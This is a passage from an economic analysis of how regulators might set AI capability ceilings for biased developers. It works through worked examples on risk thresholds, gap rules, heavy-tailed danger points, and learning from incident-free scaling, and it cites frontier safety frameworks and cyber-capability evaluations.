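| 0.46 or less | 1,000 | all | 21.6 |

As with saving, a stronger bias lowers the ceiling and makes it bind more often, until only one level remains. The next table is for a decider with a β of 0.69.

| M | Rule-writer's ideal | Free choice | Under the ceiling | Risk under the ceiling |
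|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 1.44% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 1.44% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 43.3 | 28.9 | 0.96% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 57.7 | 28.9 | 0.72% |

The ceiling has no effect when the evidence is most alarming. With M at 1,000, the decider would stop at 14.4 even without the ceiling, and that is still too far.

At this β, full flexibility falls short of the rule-writer's ideal by an average of 0.076, which is as bad as losing about 7% of the capability in every case. A fixed level of 21.6 also falls short by 0.076, but for a different reason. Its average risk is exactly 1%, but it allows too much risk when M is low and too little capability when M is high. The shortfall under the ceiling is 0.039, about half as large.

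Taken literally, the fixed level would require a developer to keep increasing capability to 21.6 even if it had alarming evidence, and it's hard to imagine a regulator ordering that. A ceiling of 21.6 that lets the developer stop earlier has a shortfall of 0.056. This ceiling is better than no rule, but stricter than it needs to be.

### How much is left to learn

If M instead lies in a narrower range, between 2,000 and 3,000, the average is still 2,500, but the decider will learn much less than before. The best rule is now a single level of 24.7 for any β up to 0.81. With the wider range, the best rule was a single level only for β up to 0.46.

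A rigid rule also falls short by much less here. A fixed level of 24.7 is only 0.007 below the ideal, because the best capability level is close to 24.7 for every value of M in the narrow range. For a decider with a β of 0.69, full flexibility still falls short by 0.076, since this shortfall depends only on β.

So the more the decider has left to learn, the less rigid the rule should be. If the rule is rigid, though, a wider range for M calls for a lower level (21.6 rather than 24.7), because spreading M out around the same average lowers its harmonic mean.

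Under the model, the common complaint that we know too little about AI to fix a threshold in advance supports flexibility only if the decider will know more when it has to choose. If it won't, leaving the choice open gains nothing, and the ignorance is a reason for a lower limit.

The switch to a single level also occurs without logarithms or a bias that multiplies the loss. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates a classical result for an expert whose bias adds a constant amount, μ, to the action they want. The news is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and losses grow with the square of the error. The best rule caps the action at 1 − μ when μ is below one half. Once μ reaches one half, the principal should ignore the expert and always take the action 1/2.

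### Who decides how bad a catastrophe would be

The model's 1% risk comes from assuming a loss of 100. If the loss is L, the rule-writer wants a risk of 1/L, and the ceiling is the harmonic mean divided by L. Raising L to 1,000 would lower the ceiling from 28.9 to 2.9, but it would not change how often the ceiling binds, because L cancels out of the condition for the cut-off. People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be should therefore disagree about the level of the ceiling but not about how rigid the rule should be.

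Choosing L means choosing a risk threshold, the term Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In their example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Karnofsky's tripwires, by contrast, are capability thresholds. In the model, the risk threshold is 1/L and the capability threshold is x̄.

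Other industries have set risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the thresholds in one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. None of these figures converts directly into the model's 1%, which is a one-off risk of a much larger disaster, but they show how widely regulators can differ. If two regulators disagreed about L by a factor of 100,000, their ceilings would differ by the same factor.

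Most regulators seem to have arrived at their numbers by copying other industries or jurisdictions. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI, because its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry, and suggest that a systematic cost-benefit analysis may be necessary. Maritime regulators did something similar when they calculated how much benefit aviation delivers for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of scientific advances. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty.

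A worse difficulty arises if the catastrophe could be human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would make the severity term in a standard risk assessment appear infinite. An infinite L puts the ceiling at zero, so the rule-writer can permit some development only by choosing a finite L, however uncomfortable that may be.

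Koessler and colleagues think regulators should choose the threshold if possible, because the harm falls on the public and developers have worse incentives. Most developers have not stated a figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% for expressing its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for it.

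Without a stated figure, the accepted risk can also creep upward. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model or the developer's own previous one. If a developer accepts an extra 1% risk with each release and then resets the baseline, ten releases carry a combined risk of nearly 10%.

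*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Even in a scenario where companies and governments adopted cost-effective mitigations, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm above 5% for every kind. These are forecasts, and nothing suggests that the experts would accept such odds. But they are well above the 1% in the model, and the study describes them as consistent with competitive pressure against precaution, which is one source of a β below 1.

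### Why the rule limits capability instead of risk

A rule-writer who cares about risk could cap it directly instead of capping capability. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they find that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine decisions. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The model's formula uses risk to set a capability threshold in this way when it divides the harmonic mean of M by L.

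In the model, a capability ceiling also has an advantage that would remain even if the estimates improved, because a developer can misreport its estimate. Suppose the rule requires the developer to keep the risk at or below 1% by its own estimate. A decider with a β of 0.69 and a true M of 2,000 wants a capability of 28.9. It can reach that level by reporting an M of 2,885, which puts the reported risk at 1% when the true risk is 1.44%. The rule still keeps capability from exceeding 40, because nobody can credibly report an M above 4,000. But the average shortfall is 0.054, compared with 0.039 under the best capability ceiling.

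Koessler and colleagues expected this behavior. A risk threshold set in advance stops a company from deciding in hindsight that whatever risk it ran was acceptable, but it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and ask different people to estimate each step toward a disaster. In the model's terms, the better these measures work, the easier M is to verify and the more attractive a rule on risk becomes.

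One weakness of a capability threshold is that capability is only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues observed that developers tended to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. This can make thresholds too strict, because malicious actors may lack access to the model or society may have other defenses. Ziosi and colleagues add that such thresholds often leave out the threat landscape, and that safeguards tied to them are harder to justify when the thresholds aren't based on a concrete harm scenario.

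In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated the harm that AI adds to cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. They compared the result with California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. On their central assumptions, a developer of a model that can carry out a whole network attack would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows to keep the harm below $1 billion a year. They stress that many of the inputs are their own guesses. They placed their lowest cyber threshold at the point where models first complete such an attack, and they say this threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

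### If the bias or the range is wrong

The formula needs β and the range of M, and the rule-writer can only estimate them. A wrong estimate of β does fairly little harm. The table gives the average shortfall when the rule-writer assumes a β of 0.69 and sets the ceiling at 28.9, but the true β is different.

| True β | Full flexibility | Ceiling of 28.9 | Fixed level of 21.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
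| 0.69 | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.090 | 0.076 |

If the decider has no bias, the ceiling is unnecessary, but the loss from it is only 0.007, so a developer that insists it has no bias gives up little by accepting one. If the bias is stronger than expected, the ceiling still prevents most of the damage. With a β of 0.5, for example, the best ceiling would be 22.8 and would leave a shortfall of 0.075, compared with 0.090 under the ceiling set for the weaker bias.

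Mistakes about the range of M matter more. If the true range is 500 to 2,000, half what the rule-writer assumed, a decider with a β of 0.69 never wants more than 28.9, so the ceiling never binds and the shortfall is the same as with no rule. If the true range is 2,000 to 8,000, the ceiling binds in every case and the shortfall is 0.149, nearly twice as much as with no rule. A ceiling set for the true range (14.4 or 57.7) would have reduced the shortfall to 0.039 in either case. An error of a factor of two in either direction therefore eliminates the ceiling's advantage over full flexibility at this β.

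A factor of two is not a large error in this field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on the best available methods for modeling AI risk. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can list the ways a reactor or a rocket might fail and assign a probability to each, but nobody can draw up a similar list for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment. The paper compares two leading proposals, neither of which is ready to use at scale. One estimates risk from a set of scenarios, and the other sets thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes whose probabilities change as evidence arrives.

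A rule-writer who knows only the average of M cannot apply the formula, because the ranges 1,000 to 4,000 and 2,000 to 3,000 have the same average but need different rules. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) studies a principal who knows the agent's bias and the average of the agent's private news, but nothing else about the distribution of that news, and who wants the best worst-case guarantee. The principal does best by drawing the cap at random from a distribution announced in advance, revealing it, and letting the agent choose freely below it. Every fixed cap does especially badly under some distribution of the news, and drawing at random hedges against all these distributions. A larger bias shifts the caps downward and makes them bind more often, as in the capability model.

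*Delegation without Priors* (2026) does not assume that even the average is known. The best rule it finds has a single default action, a forbidden gap above it, and sometimes a range of free choice with random limits above that gap. Both results use a demanding standard, since they assume the worst about the distribution. Jia concedes that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, and it would be hard to explain to the public that a lottery had decided how capable an AI system could become. Still, the theoretical case for one fixed ceiling is weaker when the rule-writer has little idea of the range.

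### Whether capability is one number

The model puts capability on a single scale and assumes that the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to M, so halving capability halves the risk. That could be true if capability is measured by a benchmark score and false if it is measured by the computing power used in training, even though both rise together. Dangerous capability has no natural unit, so the assumption becomes a factual claim only once the rule-writer has chosen a scale.

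Even within one field, a single scale may not be enough. Anterola and colleagues describe cyber capability as "not one-dimensional". They cite an outside analysis that put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at developing exploits for software flaws, though its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. They therefore propose separate thresholds for finding flaws, developing exploits and carrying out complete attacks.

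They test complete attacks with a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two attempts out of ten and Mythos Preview in six, while earlier models never finished. But the success rate keeps rising as the model is allowed more computation per attempt. The same model could be below a ceiling with little computation and above it with more, so Anterola and colleagues fix the amount of computation as part of the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends thresholds precise enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed them.

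If several capabilities each have their own danger point, and their benefits and harms are separate, the rule-writer can apply the formula to each one. But the risks add up, so five capabilities at 1% each have a combined risk of almost 5%, and keeping the total at 1% would mean cutting every ceiling to about a fifth of its level. American regulators of rocket launches faced a similar problem. According to Koessler and colleagues, they used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), and later replaced those limits with one of 100 in a million for all three combined. Separate ceilings work less well when the danger comes from a combination of capabilities, as when a model that can plan a long operation also learns to write exploits.

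The danger point can also move. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects developers to keep revising capability thresholds because society is adapting to AI systems. Better defenses would raise M for a given capability, and a wider release of the model could lower it. A ceiling can therefore become too strict or too loose even if every estimate behind it was correct when the rule-writer set it.

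## When a single ceiling is not the best rule

A plain ceiling is the best rule only if the likelihood of M does not fall too steeply as M rises. Under Assumption A from the savings problem, it can fall by at most 1/(1 − β) percent for each 1 percent rise in M, which is 2 percent if β is 0.5.

Suppose that β is 0.5, so a decider with M at 1,000 freely chooses a capability of 20 and one with M at 1,200 chooses 24. The ceiling is well above these levels, and the rule-writer also forbids everything between 20 and 24. As in the savings model, the deciders who would have chosen a level in this gap move to one of its ends. Those with M below about 1,100 drop to 20, and the others rise to 24. All of them were already above the rule-writer's ideal, where a step up does more harm than an equal step down does good. The gap therefore improves on the ceiling alone only if the likelihood of a given M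 falls by more than about 30 percent between 1,000 and 1,200.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) proved in *Supplement to “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* that if the likelihood falls too steeply throughout a stretch of the free range, the rule-writer gains by forbidding the whole stretch, and forbidding a smaller gap within it does no better.

### Two permitted levels

In the extreme case, the evidence has only two possible outcomes, as when it comes from one decisive experiment. Suppose the evidence will show that M is either 1,000 or 4,000, with equal probability. The rule-writer's ideal capability is 10 if M is 1,000 and 40 if M is 4,000, so the rule permits only those two levels.

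When M is 1,000, moving from 10 to 40 gains the decider ln 4, or 1.39. The move also raises the risk from 1% to 4%, which adds 3 to the expected loss, but the decider counts this as 3β. It therefore stays at 10 if β is at least 0.46. When M is 4,000, the same move adds only 0.75 to the expected loss, so the decider always makes it. A decider with a β of at least 0.46 thus picks the right level in both cases, even though it is biased and nobody can check its evidence.

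No ceiling can do this. The table compares the alternatives when β is 0.5.

| Rule | Choice if M = 1,000 | Choice if M = 4,000 | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 80 | 0.307 |
| Single level of 16 | 16 | 16 | 0.223 |
| Best ceiling (40) | 20 | 40 | 0.153 |
| Only 10 or 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

When the evidence is alarming, the decider would like to overshoot a little, to 20. The two-level rule allows only a large overshoot, which even a biased decider considers too dangerous.

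If β is below 0.46, the decider would choose 40 in both cases, so the rule-writer has to make the upper level less tempting by raising it. With β at 0.4, the best pair is about 11 and 47. A capability of 47 is more than the rule-writer wants in either case, but it is dangerous enough when M is 1,000 that the decider chooses 11. Amador and colleagues found the same pattern for saving, where the high-need option has to allow more spending than is ideal once the temptation is strong enough. When β falls to the ratio of the two values of M, here 0.25, the best rule is a single level of 16 for both cases.

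The two-level rule works badly if there are cases in the middle. With β at 0.5, a decider chooses 40 whenever M is above about 1,080, so a decider with M at 1,500 would run a risk of 2.7%. If M is equally likely to be anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000 and β is 0.69, the rule's average shortfall is 0.14, compared with 0.039 for the best ceiling and 0.076 for no rule. A rule-writer should leave a gap only when confident that few cases will fall inside it.

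A literal gap would also be hard to defend in public, since it forbids a system with a capability of 20 and permits one with a capability of 40. Tiered safety levels, which many AI developers use in their policies, can have a similar effect while seeming less strange. A tier is not itself a gap if the developer can choose any capability within it. But if every model past a boundary needs all the safeguards of the next tier, a small step past the boundary requires the same safeguards as a large one and is rarely worth taking.

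With the boundary at 10, a ceiling at 40 and β at 0.5, a decider can gain at most 0.19 by crossing the boundary when M is 1,000, and at most 1.01 when M is 4,000. Safeguards with an immediate cost between those figures will therefore stop the decider in the first case but not in the second. If they cost 0.2 and did nothing for safety, the average shortfall would be 0.10, still less than the 0.153 under the ceiling alone. For this purpose, the boundary should carry a substantial cost all at once, because a developer that phases in its safeguards gradually as capability rises loses the effect.

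### Burning money

Useless safeguards would be a form of money burning. The rule-writer doesn't need money burning with only the two cases above, because the two-level rule already achieves the ideal without waste. An example from the savings model shows that adding a third case can make it useful.

Suppose θ is almost always 0.25 or 4, and very occasionally 0.5. U and W are natural logarithms, the budget is 1 and β is 0.4. The ideal amount to spend is 0.2 when θ is 0.25 and 0.8 when θ is 4. If the rule permits only those two amounts, each of the common types picks the right one, but the rare type spends 0.8 when it should spend 0.333.

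The rule-writer would like to add an option for this type. An option that uses the whole budget has to set spending at 0.596 or more, because anything between 0.2 and 0.596 would also attract the decider with θ at 0.25. A better option is to spend 0.348, save 0.566 and throw away the remaining 0.086. The rare type is just willing to accept this, but the waste stops it from attracting the decider with θ at 0.25, who minds losing savings more, relative to the value of spending now, than the rare type does.

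The waste is worthwhile because it rarely happens. Amador and colleagues proved that burning money for the middle type is best when that type is rare enough and β lies in the range where the bias is strong enough to make the low type want the middle type's ideal option, but too weak to make it want the high type's. They also found numerical examples with a stronger bias where burning money is best even though the middle type is not rare.

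They thought that with only two types the best rule never burned money. Ambrus and Egorov's 2013 comment showed that neither this nor the claim about the pooled choice holds in general. Their earlier working paper, *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012), traced the disagreement to an unstated assumption that the decider always saves something.

The reason is easiest to see with two types. To stop the low type from taking the high type's option, the rule-writer shifts that option toward more spending and less saving, just as it raised the upper capability level from 40 to 47. Once the option leaves nothing to save, the rule-writer can't shift it any further. If the low type still prefers it, the rule-writer can make it less attractive only by destroying part of the money. The high type then withdraws everything and pays a penalty. Ambrus and Egorov found that, for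 any utility function that fits the original framework, this happens across a whole range of parameter values.

Much of the original paper still holds. The best rule still pools the highest types, since that argument only removes options and does not depend on how much anyone saves. When the bias is mild enough, two types still pick their ideal options unaided. The case for a plain minimum under Assumption A also holds, provided the minimum is above zero. The worked examples here are unaffected because they use logarithms, which make saving nothing infinitely bad. In the capability model, the counterpart of saving nothing would be a permitted level at which catastrophe is certain.

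### If the danger may be extremely far off

Some people think the danger point may be far beyond anything developers will build soon. In the capability model, this means that M might be enormous, and the best rule depends on how quickly the probability of large values falls.

The Pareto distribution describes the tail with one number, its index a. The chance that M is at least k times its minimum value is 1/k^a, so a smaller index means a fatter tail. In the savings model, the jump from full flexibility to a single choice for everybody happens when the index of θ rises past 1/(1 − β).

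In the capability model, the jump comes one unit lower because the rule-writer gives each case a weight of 1/M, which thins the tail. The same answer follows from the harmonic mean. For a Pareto distribution, the harmonic mean of M above any cut-off is (a + 1)/a times the cut-off. The decider at the cut-off exaggerates by a factor of 1/β. Raising the ceiling therefore helps when (a + 1)/a is more than 1/β, or equivalently when a is below β/(1 − β). This comparison is the same at every cut-off, so the rule-writer should either keep raising the ceiling forever or lower it until it binds everyone.

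| β | Jump in the savings model | Jump in the capability model | Chance, at the jump, that M is at least 10 times its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 in a billion |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | about 1 in 200 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

If β is 0.7 and two people disagree only about whether the chance of a tenfold M is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, one should want no rule and the other should want a single fixed level.

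The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because choosing the wrong kind of rule near the jump adds little to the average shortfall. At an index of exactly 2.3, no rule, a single level and every ceiling in between all have the same average shortfall, 0.072. With no rule, the shortfall is also 0.072 at indexes of 2 and 3, while with the best single level it is 0.095 at 2 and 0.046 at 3.

A more serious difficulty is that the ceiling depends heavily on the most extreme case. Nothing really has an infinite tail, and once M has a largest possible value, the best rule again includes a ceiling. If β is 0.7, the index is 2 and M ranges from 1,000 to 100,000, the best ceiling is about 357, and it binds in roughly one case in 670. Doubling the maximum doubles the ceiling. With an index of 3, the best rule is a single level of 13.3. To choose between 13.3 and 357, a rule-writer would have to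 estimate the shape of the tail from cases nobody has observed, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that well enough.

Someone who believes that the danger may be extremely far off has a reason to want flexibility, but almost no reason to want a higher fixed level. The best single level is 13.3 at an index of 3 and rises only to 15 at an index of 2. Even the case for flexibility requires that the decider might one day see evidence establishing that the danger is so remote. Otherwise M will never be that large, and the belief doesn't make the tail fatter.

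### If nobody knows the bias

Gap rules are more sensitive than ceilings to a mistake about β. Suppose the rule-writer permits only 10 and 40, but the decider's β is actually 0.4. The decider then chooses 40 in both cases. The average shortfall is 0.81, compared with 0.58 under no rule and 0.29 under a ceiling of 40. Raising the upper level to 50 would keep the rule working for any β down to about 0.40, and would add only 0.013 to the average shortfall if the rule-writer was right about β.

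When setting a ceiling, the rule-writer can treat an unknown β as part of the news, because a developer that wants to go far may have either reassuring evidence or a strong bias. Amador and colleagues showed that a plain minimum on savings is still best in this case if the combined distribution satisfies a condition like Assumption A.

Suppose again that M is equally likely to be anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000. The best ceiling is 22.8 for a decider known to have a β of 0.5, and 36.1 for one known to have a β of 0.9. If the two are equally likely and the rule-writer can't tell which it faces, the best ceiling is 26.4. This is closer to 22.8 than to 36.1 because the ceiling binds more often on the more biased decider.

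If the decider can resist temptation with effort, and φ (phi) measures how hard that is, it acts as if its β were (1 + βφ)/(1 + φ). With β at 0.5 and φ at 1, this is 0.75. Resisting is still unpleasant, so a tempting option can do harm even if the decider never takes it. The minimum rises as resisting gets harder, and as φ grows without limit, the decider behaves like the original one with no self-control.

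The rule-writer could instead offer several rules and let each decider pick the one that suits its bias. Galperti (2015), in *Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency*, studied this approach for people who know how inconsistent they are, when the provider of a commitment device can also charge and pay them. If the provider can observe each person's inconsistency, commitment and flexibility no longer conflict. For example, a savings account can reward deposits and penalize withdrawals by just enough to offset each person's bias, so that everyone responds to news as they would have wished in advance.

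If the provider cannot observe who is consistent, consistent people want the account meant for inconsistent ones, because they expect to collect more of the rewards and face fewer of the penalties. The provider discourages them by making that account less flexible at both ends. *Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti 2013), an earlier version, gives the example of someone who should deposit 2 or 1, or withdraw 1 or 2, depending on circumstances. The inconsistent person's account might lead them to deposit 0.9 in both cases where they should deposit and withdraw 0.5 in both cases where they should withdraw. To keep inconsistent people out of the consistent person's account, the provider may have to add a tempting option to it that the consistent person will never use.

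Galperti points out that this problem doesn't arise in the model of Amador and colleagues, because it has no payments and a consistent person gains nothing from a rule that only removes options. Galperti's inconsistent people want help keeping to their own plans, so those with a strong bias might choose strict ceilings if allowed to pick their own. But an AI developer whose β is below 1 because most of the harm would fall on others doesn't share the rule-writer's aims even in advance, so it would pick the loosest ceiling on offer.

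The menu also fails for people who are unaware of their bias. *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2023) models such households, with a government that can move money between them. When every household has the same known β, a single account with a moderate penalty for early withdrawal comes close to the best possible system. When β varies and the government knows only its distribution, two accounts come close, one completely liquid and the other completely locked until retirement. Together they amount to a minimum-savings rule. The locked account helps the most biased households a great deal and harms the least biased very little, so the government does not need to know how biased each household is.

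## Learning where the danger lies while capability rises

In the capability model, the decider chose a level once, based on the evidence it had. In practice, a developer raises capability in steps and can see after each one whether anything has gone wrong. If crossing the danger point immediately causes a visible catastrophe, each step without one proves that the danger point is at a higher level of capability.

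### The stopping rule

Suppose each step brings a gain of 1 and crossing the danger point brings a loss of L. The loss counts as a later consequence, even though the crossing is immediately visible, because most of the harm occurs over the following years or falls on other people.

Let h(x) be the chance that the next step crosses the danger point when the developer has reached level x safely. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. If f is the density of the danger point and F(x) is the probability that it lies at or below x, then

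h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

The learning is in the division. Reaching x safely rules out every lower danger point and spreads their probability over the levels that remain.

Another step is worth taking as long as its gain exceeds the expected loss, so

- the rule-writer stops where 1 = h(x)L
- the decider stops where 1 = h(x)βL.

For example, suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100 and L is 40. If it has not been crossed by level 60, it must lie in the remaining 40 steps, so the next step has a 1 in 40 chance of crossing it. The expected loss is then 1, the same as the gain, and the rule-writer stops. A decider with a β of 0.7 counts the loss as 28 and continues until only 28 steps remain, at level 72. The extra 12 steps carry a 30% chance of crossing the danger point. By the rule-writer's count, they bring an average gain of 10.2 and an expected loss of 12.

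These round numbers make the catastrophe rather mild. Even the rule-writer accepts a 60% chance of catastrophe on the way to 60, because the loss is no greater than the value of 40 steps. The table shows the results for other losses.

| Loss, in steps of gain | Rule-writer stops at | Decider stops at, β = 0.7 | Chance that the extra steps cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 86 | 30% |
| 40 | 60 | 72 | 30% |
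| 80 | 20 | 44 | 30% |
| 120 | 0 | 16 | 16% |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With danger points spread evenly like this, the extra risk is 1 − β as long as the rule-writer wants to take any steps. The rule-writer would not start if the loss is above 100, and the decider would not start if it is above about 143.

The two disagree only because the location of the danger point is uncertain. If everybody knew it was at 80, the decider would also stop just short of it, since one more step would gain 1 and lose 28.

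Economists worked out this rule for natural resources. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) gives a general proof and credits the result to Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel, who published it in 1994. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) applied similar reasoning to a numerical model of the climate and the economy, in which a policymaker learns where a threshold lies from how the climate responds in each period. In that model, the possibility of tipping made the best carbon tax rise more strongly over time and lowered the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

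### What a clean record is worth

In the example, 60 steps without an incident are no reassurance about the next one, though a developer at level 60 might cite them as evidence that the worries are exaggerated. The hazard has risen from 1% at the start to 2.5%, because fewer levels remain where the danger point could be.

When the rule-writer chose a ceiling of 60, it already knew that any developer still going at 60 would have 60 clean steps behind it, and it took this into account. As long as survival is the only evidence, that ceiling gives the rule-writer everything it wants, and nobody gains from flexibility.

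A ceiling needs slack only for evidence that the rule-writer can't foresee. Suppose that on the way up the decider privately learns where the range of possible danger points ends, which could be anywhere from 80 to 120. The rule-writer wants to stop 40 steps before the end, and the decider wants to stop 28 steps before it. This is the same problem as in the previous sections, except that the bias now adds a constant 12 steps instead of acting as a multiplier. The best rule is still a ceiling, at about 67, with free choice below it. The ceiling binds in roughly five cases out of eight.

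All this assumes that the hazard rises, as it does when the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere in a range. If the hazard is constant, the developer learns nothing about the next step from a clean record and faces the same choice at every level. With a hazard of 2% and a loss of 40, the expected loss per step is 0.8, so the rule-writer would never stop. With a hazard of 3%, it is 1.2, so the rule-writer would never start, while a decider with a β of 0.7 would count it as 0.84 and never stop. A trigger at level 50 is therefore no better justified than one at 5 or 500, unless the gain per step shrinks as capability rises, which would give a reason to stop somewhere.

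A rule-writer facing a constant hazard may still want to limit the pace. Martimort and Guillouet (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, modeled a decision-maker who chooses how fast to use a risky technology. A disaster can happen at any time, but it becomes more likely once total past use exceeds an unknown tipping point. If the hazard of reaching that point is constant and the decision-maker would notice at once when it is passed, the best pace stays the same however much use has accumulated. That pace is above zero but slower than would be best if only the present mattered.

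The hazard can also fall. Suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie in the first 20 steps or the last 20 of the 100, and never in between. With a loss of 40, the first step just breaks even, and each of the next 19 is a bad bet on its own. But the 60 steps after those are safe, so a rule-writer who looks ahead goes to 80, for an average gain of 45 and an expected loss of 20. At 80 the hazard jumps to 5%, and the decider with a β of 0.7 stops there as well. Here a clean record at level 20 does show that the next steps are safe, and a limit set by comparing only the next step's gain and loss would be much too strict. Liski and Salanié exclude such cases by assuming the hazard never falls.

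A level-based trigger therefore makes most sense if people think the danger point lies within a known range and gets nearer with every step in capability. Someone who has no idea of the range, and thinks each doubling of capability is about as risky as the last, has little basis for setting the trigger at one level rather than another.

### After an overshoot

If the decider has passed 60 and reached 72 without a catastrophe, the rule-writer has no reason to order a retreat, because the levels up to 72 have turned out to be safe and going back would give up gains for nothing. Liski and Salanié credit Tsur and Zemel with a result that covers this case. The best path rises to the stopping level if it starts below it and stays where it is if it starts above it, unless the starting level is so high that it would be undesirable even without any risk of catastrophe.

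A developer has less to fear from breaking the limit if it expects the rule-writer to accept the new capability level once the developer has survived reaching it. To penalize the developer, the rule-writer would then have to enforce a rule it no longer wants to apply for its own sake. The extra steps were dangerous when the developer took them, but the only evidence afterwards is that nothing happened.

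### When a catastrophe takes time to appear

The argument so far assumes we would know immediately that we had passed the danger point. But a model could have a flaw that does nothing until somebody exploits it, or a stolen copy could circulate for years before anyone uses it. In Liski and Salanié's general model of this situation, passing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that happens only after a random delay. The planner doesn't see the catastrophe being triggered, only the catastrophe itself. They compare the situation to a skater who could still turn back after the first crack in the ice.

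They define the "legacy" of the past as the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Suppose a developer has climbed quickly to 60 in the earlier example, and a triggered catastrophe takes five years on average to appear. The table shows how slowly the legacy falls if the developer then stops.

| Years at level 60 without a catastrophe | Probability that the danger point has been crossed |
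|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 17% |

If crossing the danger point showed at once, the probability of having crossed it would drop to zero as soon as the developer reached 60 safely. Because of the delay, a year without visible harm is only weak evidence that the developer has not crossed it. A capability test would also give the same score to two developers with quite different chances of having crossed. A developer that reached 60 five years ago and has seen no harm since has a 36% chance, while one that has just reached 60 has a 60% chance.

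One way the delay changes the stopping rule is through ordinary discounting. A later loss counts for less, which favors going further. With an average delay of five years and a discount rate of 5% a year, the loss of 40 shrinks to 32, and a planner who knew that nothing had gone wrong so far would stop at 68 instead of 60.

The second change comes from the legacy. Writing π for the legacy, D for the damage a catastrophe would do and D′ for the damage added by one more unit of capability, the planner in the rising case stops where

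gain per step = discount factor × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′].

The first term in the brackets is the risk of triggering a catastrophe, which matters only if nothing has triggered one yet. The second is the risk of worsening a catastrophe that has already been triggered.

If the damage is the same whatever the developer does next, so that D′ is zero, a high legacy makes the planner bolder, since caution is wasted if the catastrophe is coming anyway. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In their carbon budget example, once the legacy exceeds a critical level, the best plan is to emit without limit, although this is certain to trigger the catastrophe.

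A high legacy makes the planner more careful if the damage depends strongly on the level at the time of the catastrophe. In a simulated pandemic with a health system that may collapse, the planner starts with a complete lockdown if the legacy is above zero, and a higher legacy makes the lockdown longer. As time passes without a collapse, the planner becomes confident that none is coming and lets infections return to their original level. In the carbon example, a planner who has already passed the ordinary stopping level should retreat only if the legacy times the discounted damage each unit adds exceeds the gain from that unit. The planner later returns to the earlier peak but never exceeds it.

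For AI, the important factual question is therefore whether pulling back would reduce the harm from a catastrophe already under way. A developer that could leave attackers less to exploit by withdrawing its most capable model has a reason to pause and resume later. If copies of the model are already everywhere, their existence is a reason to continue. A biased decider will prefer the second argument, and outsiders will have trouble disproving it.

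Liski and Salanié suggest that something like this happened during Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus was essentially uncontainable, which corresponds to a high legacy, and Sweden had lenient policies. Finland and Norway imposed stricter measures early on, hoping to prevent the catastrophe. This is an interpretation after the fact, but it shows how governments with similar values can choose opposite policies because they disagree about whether it is already too late.

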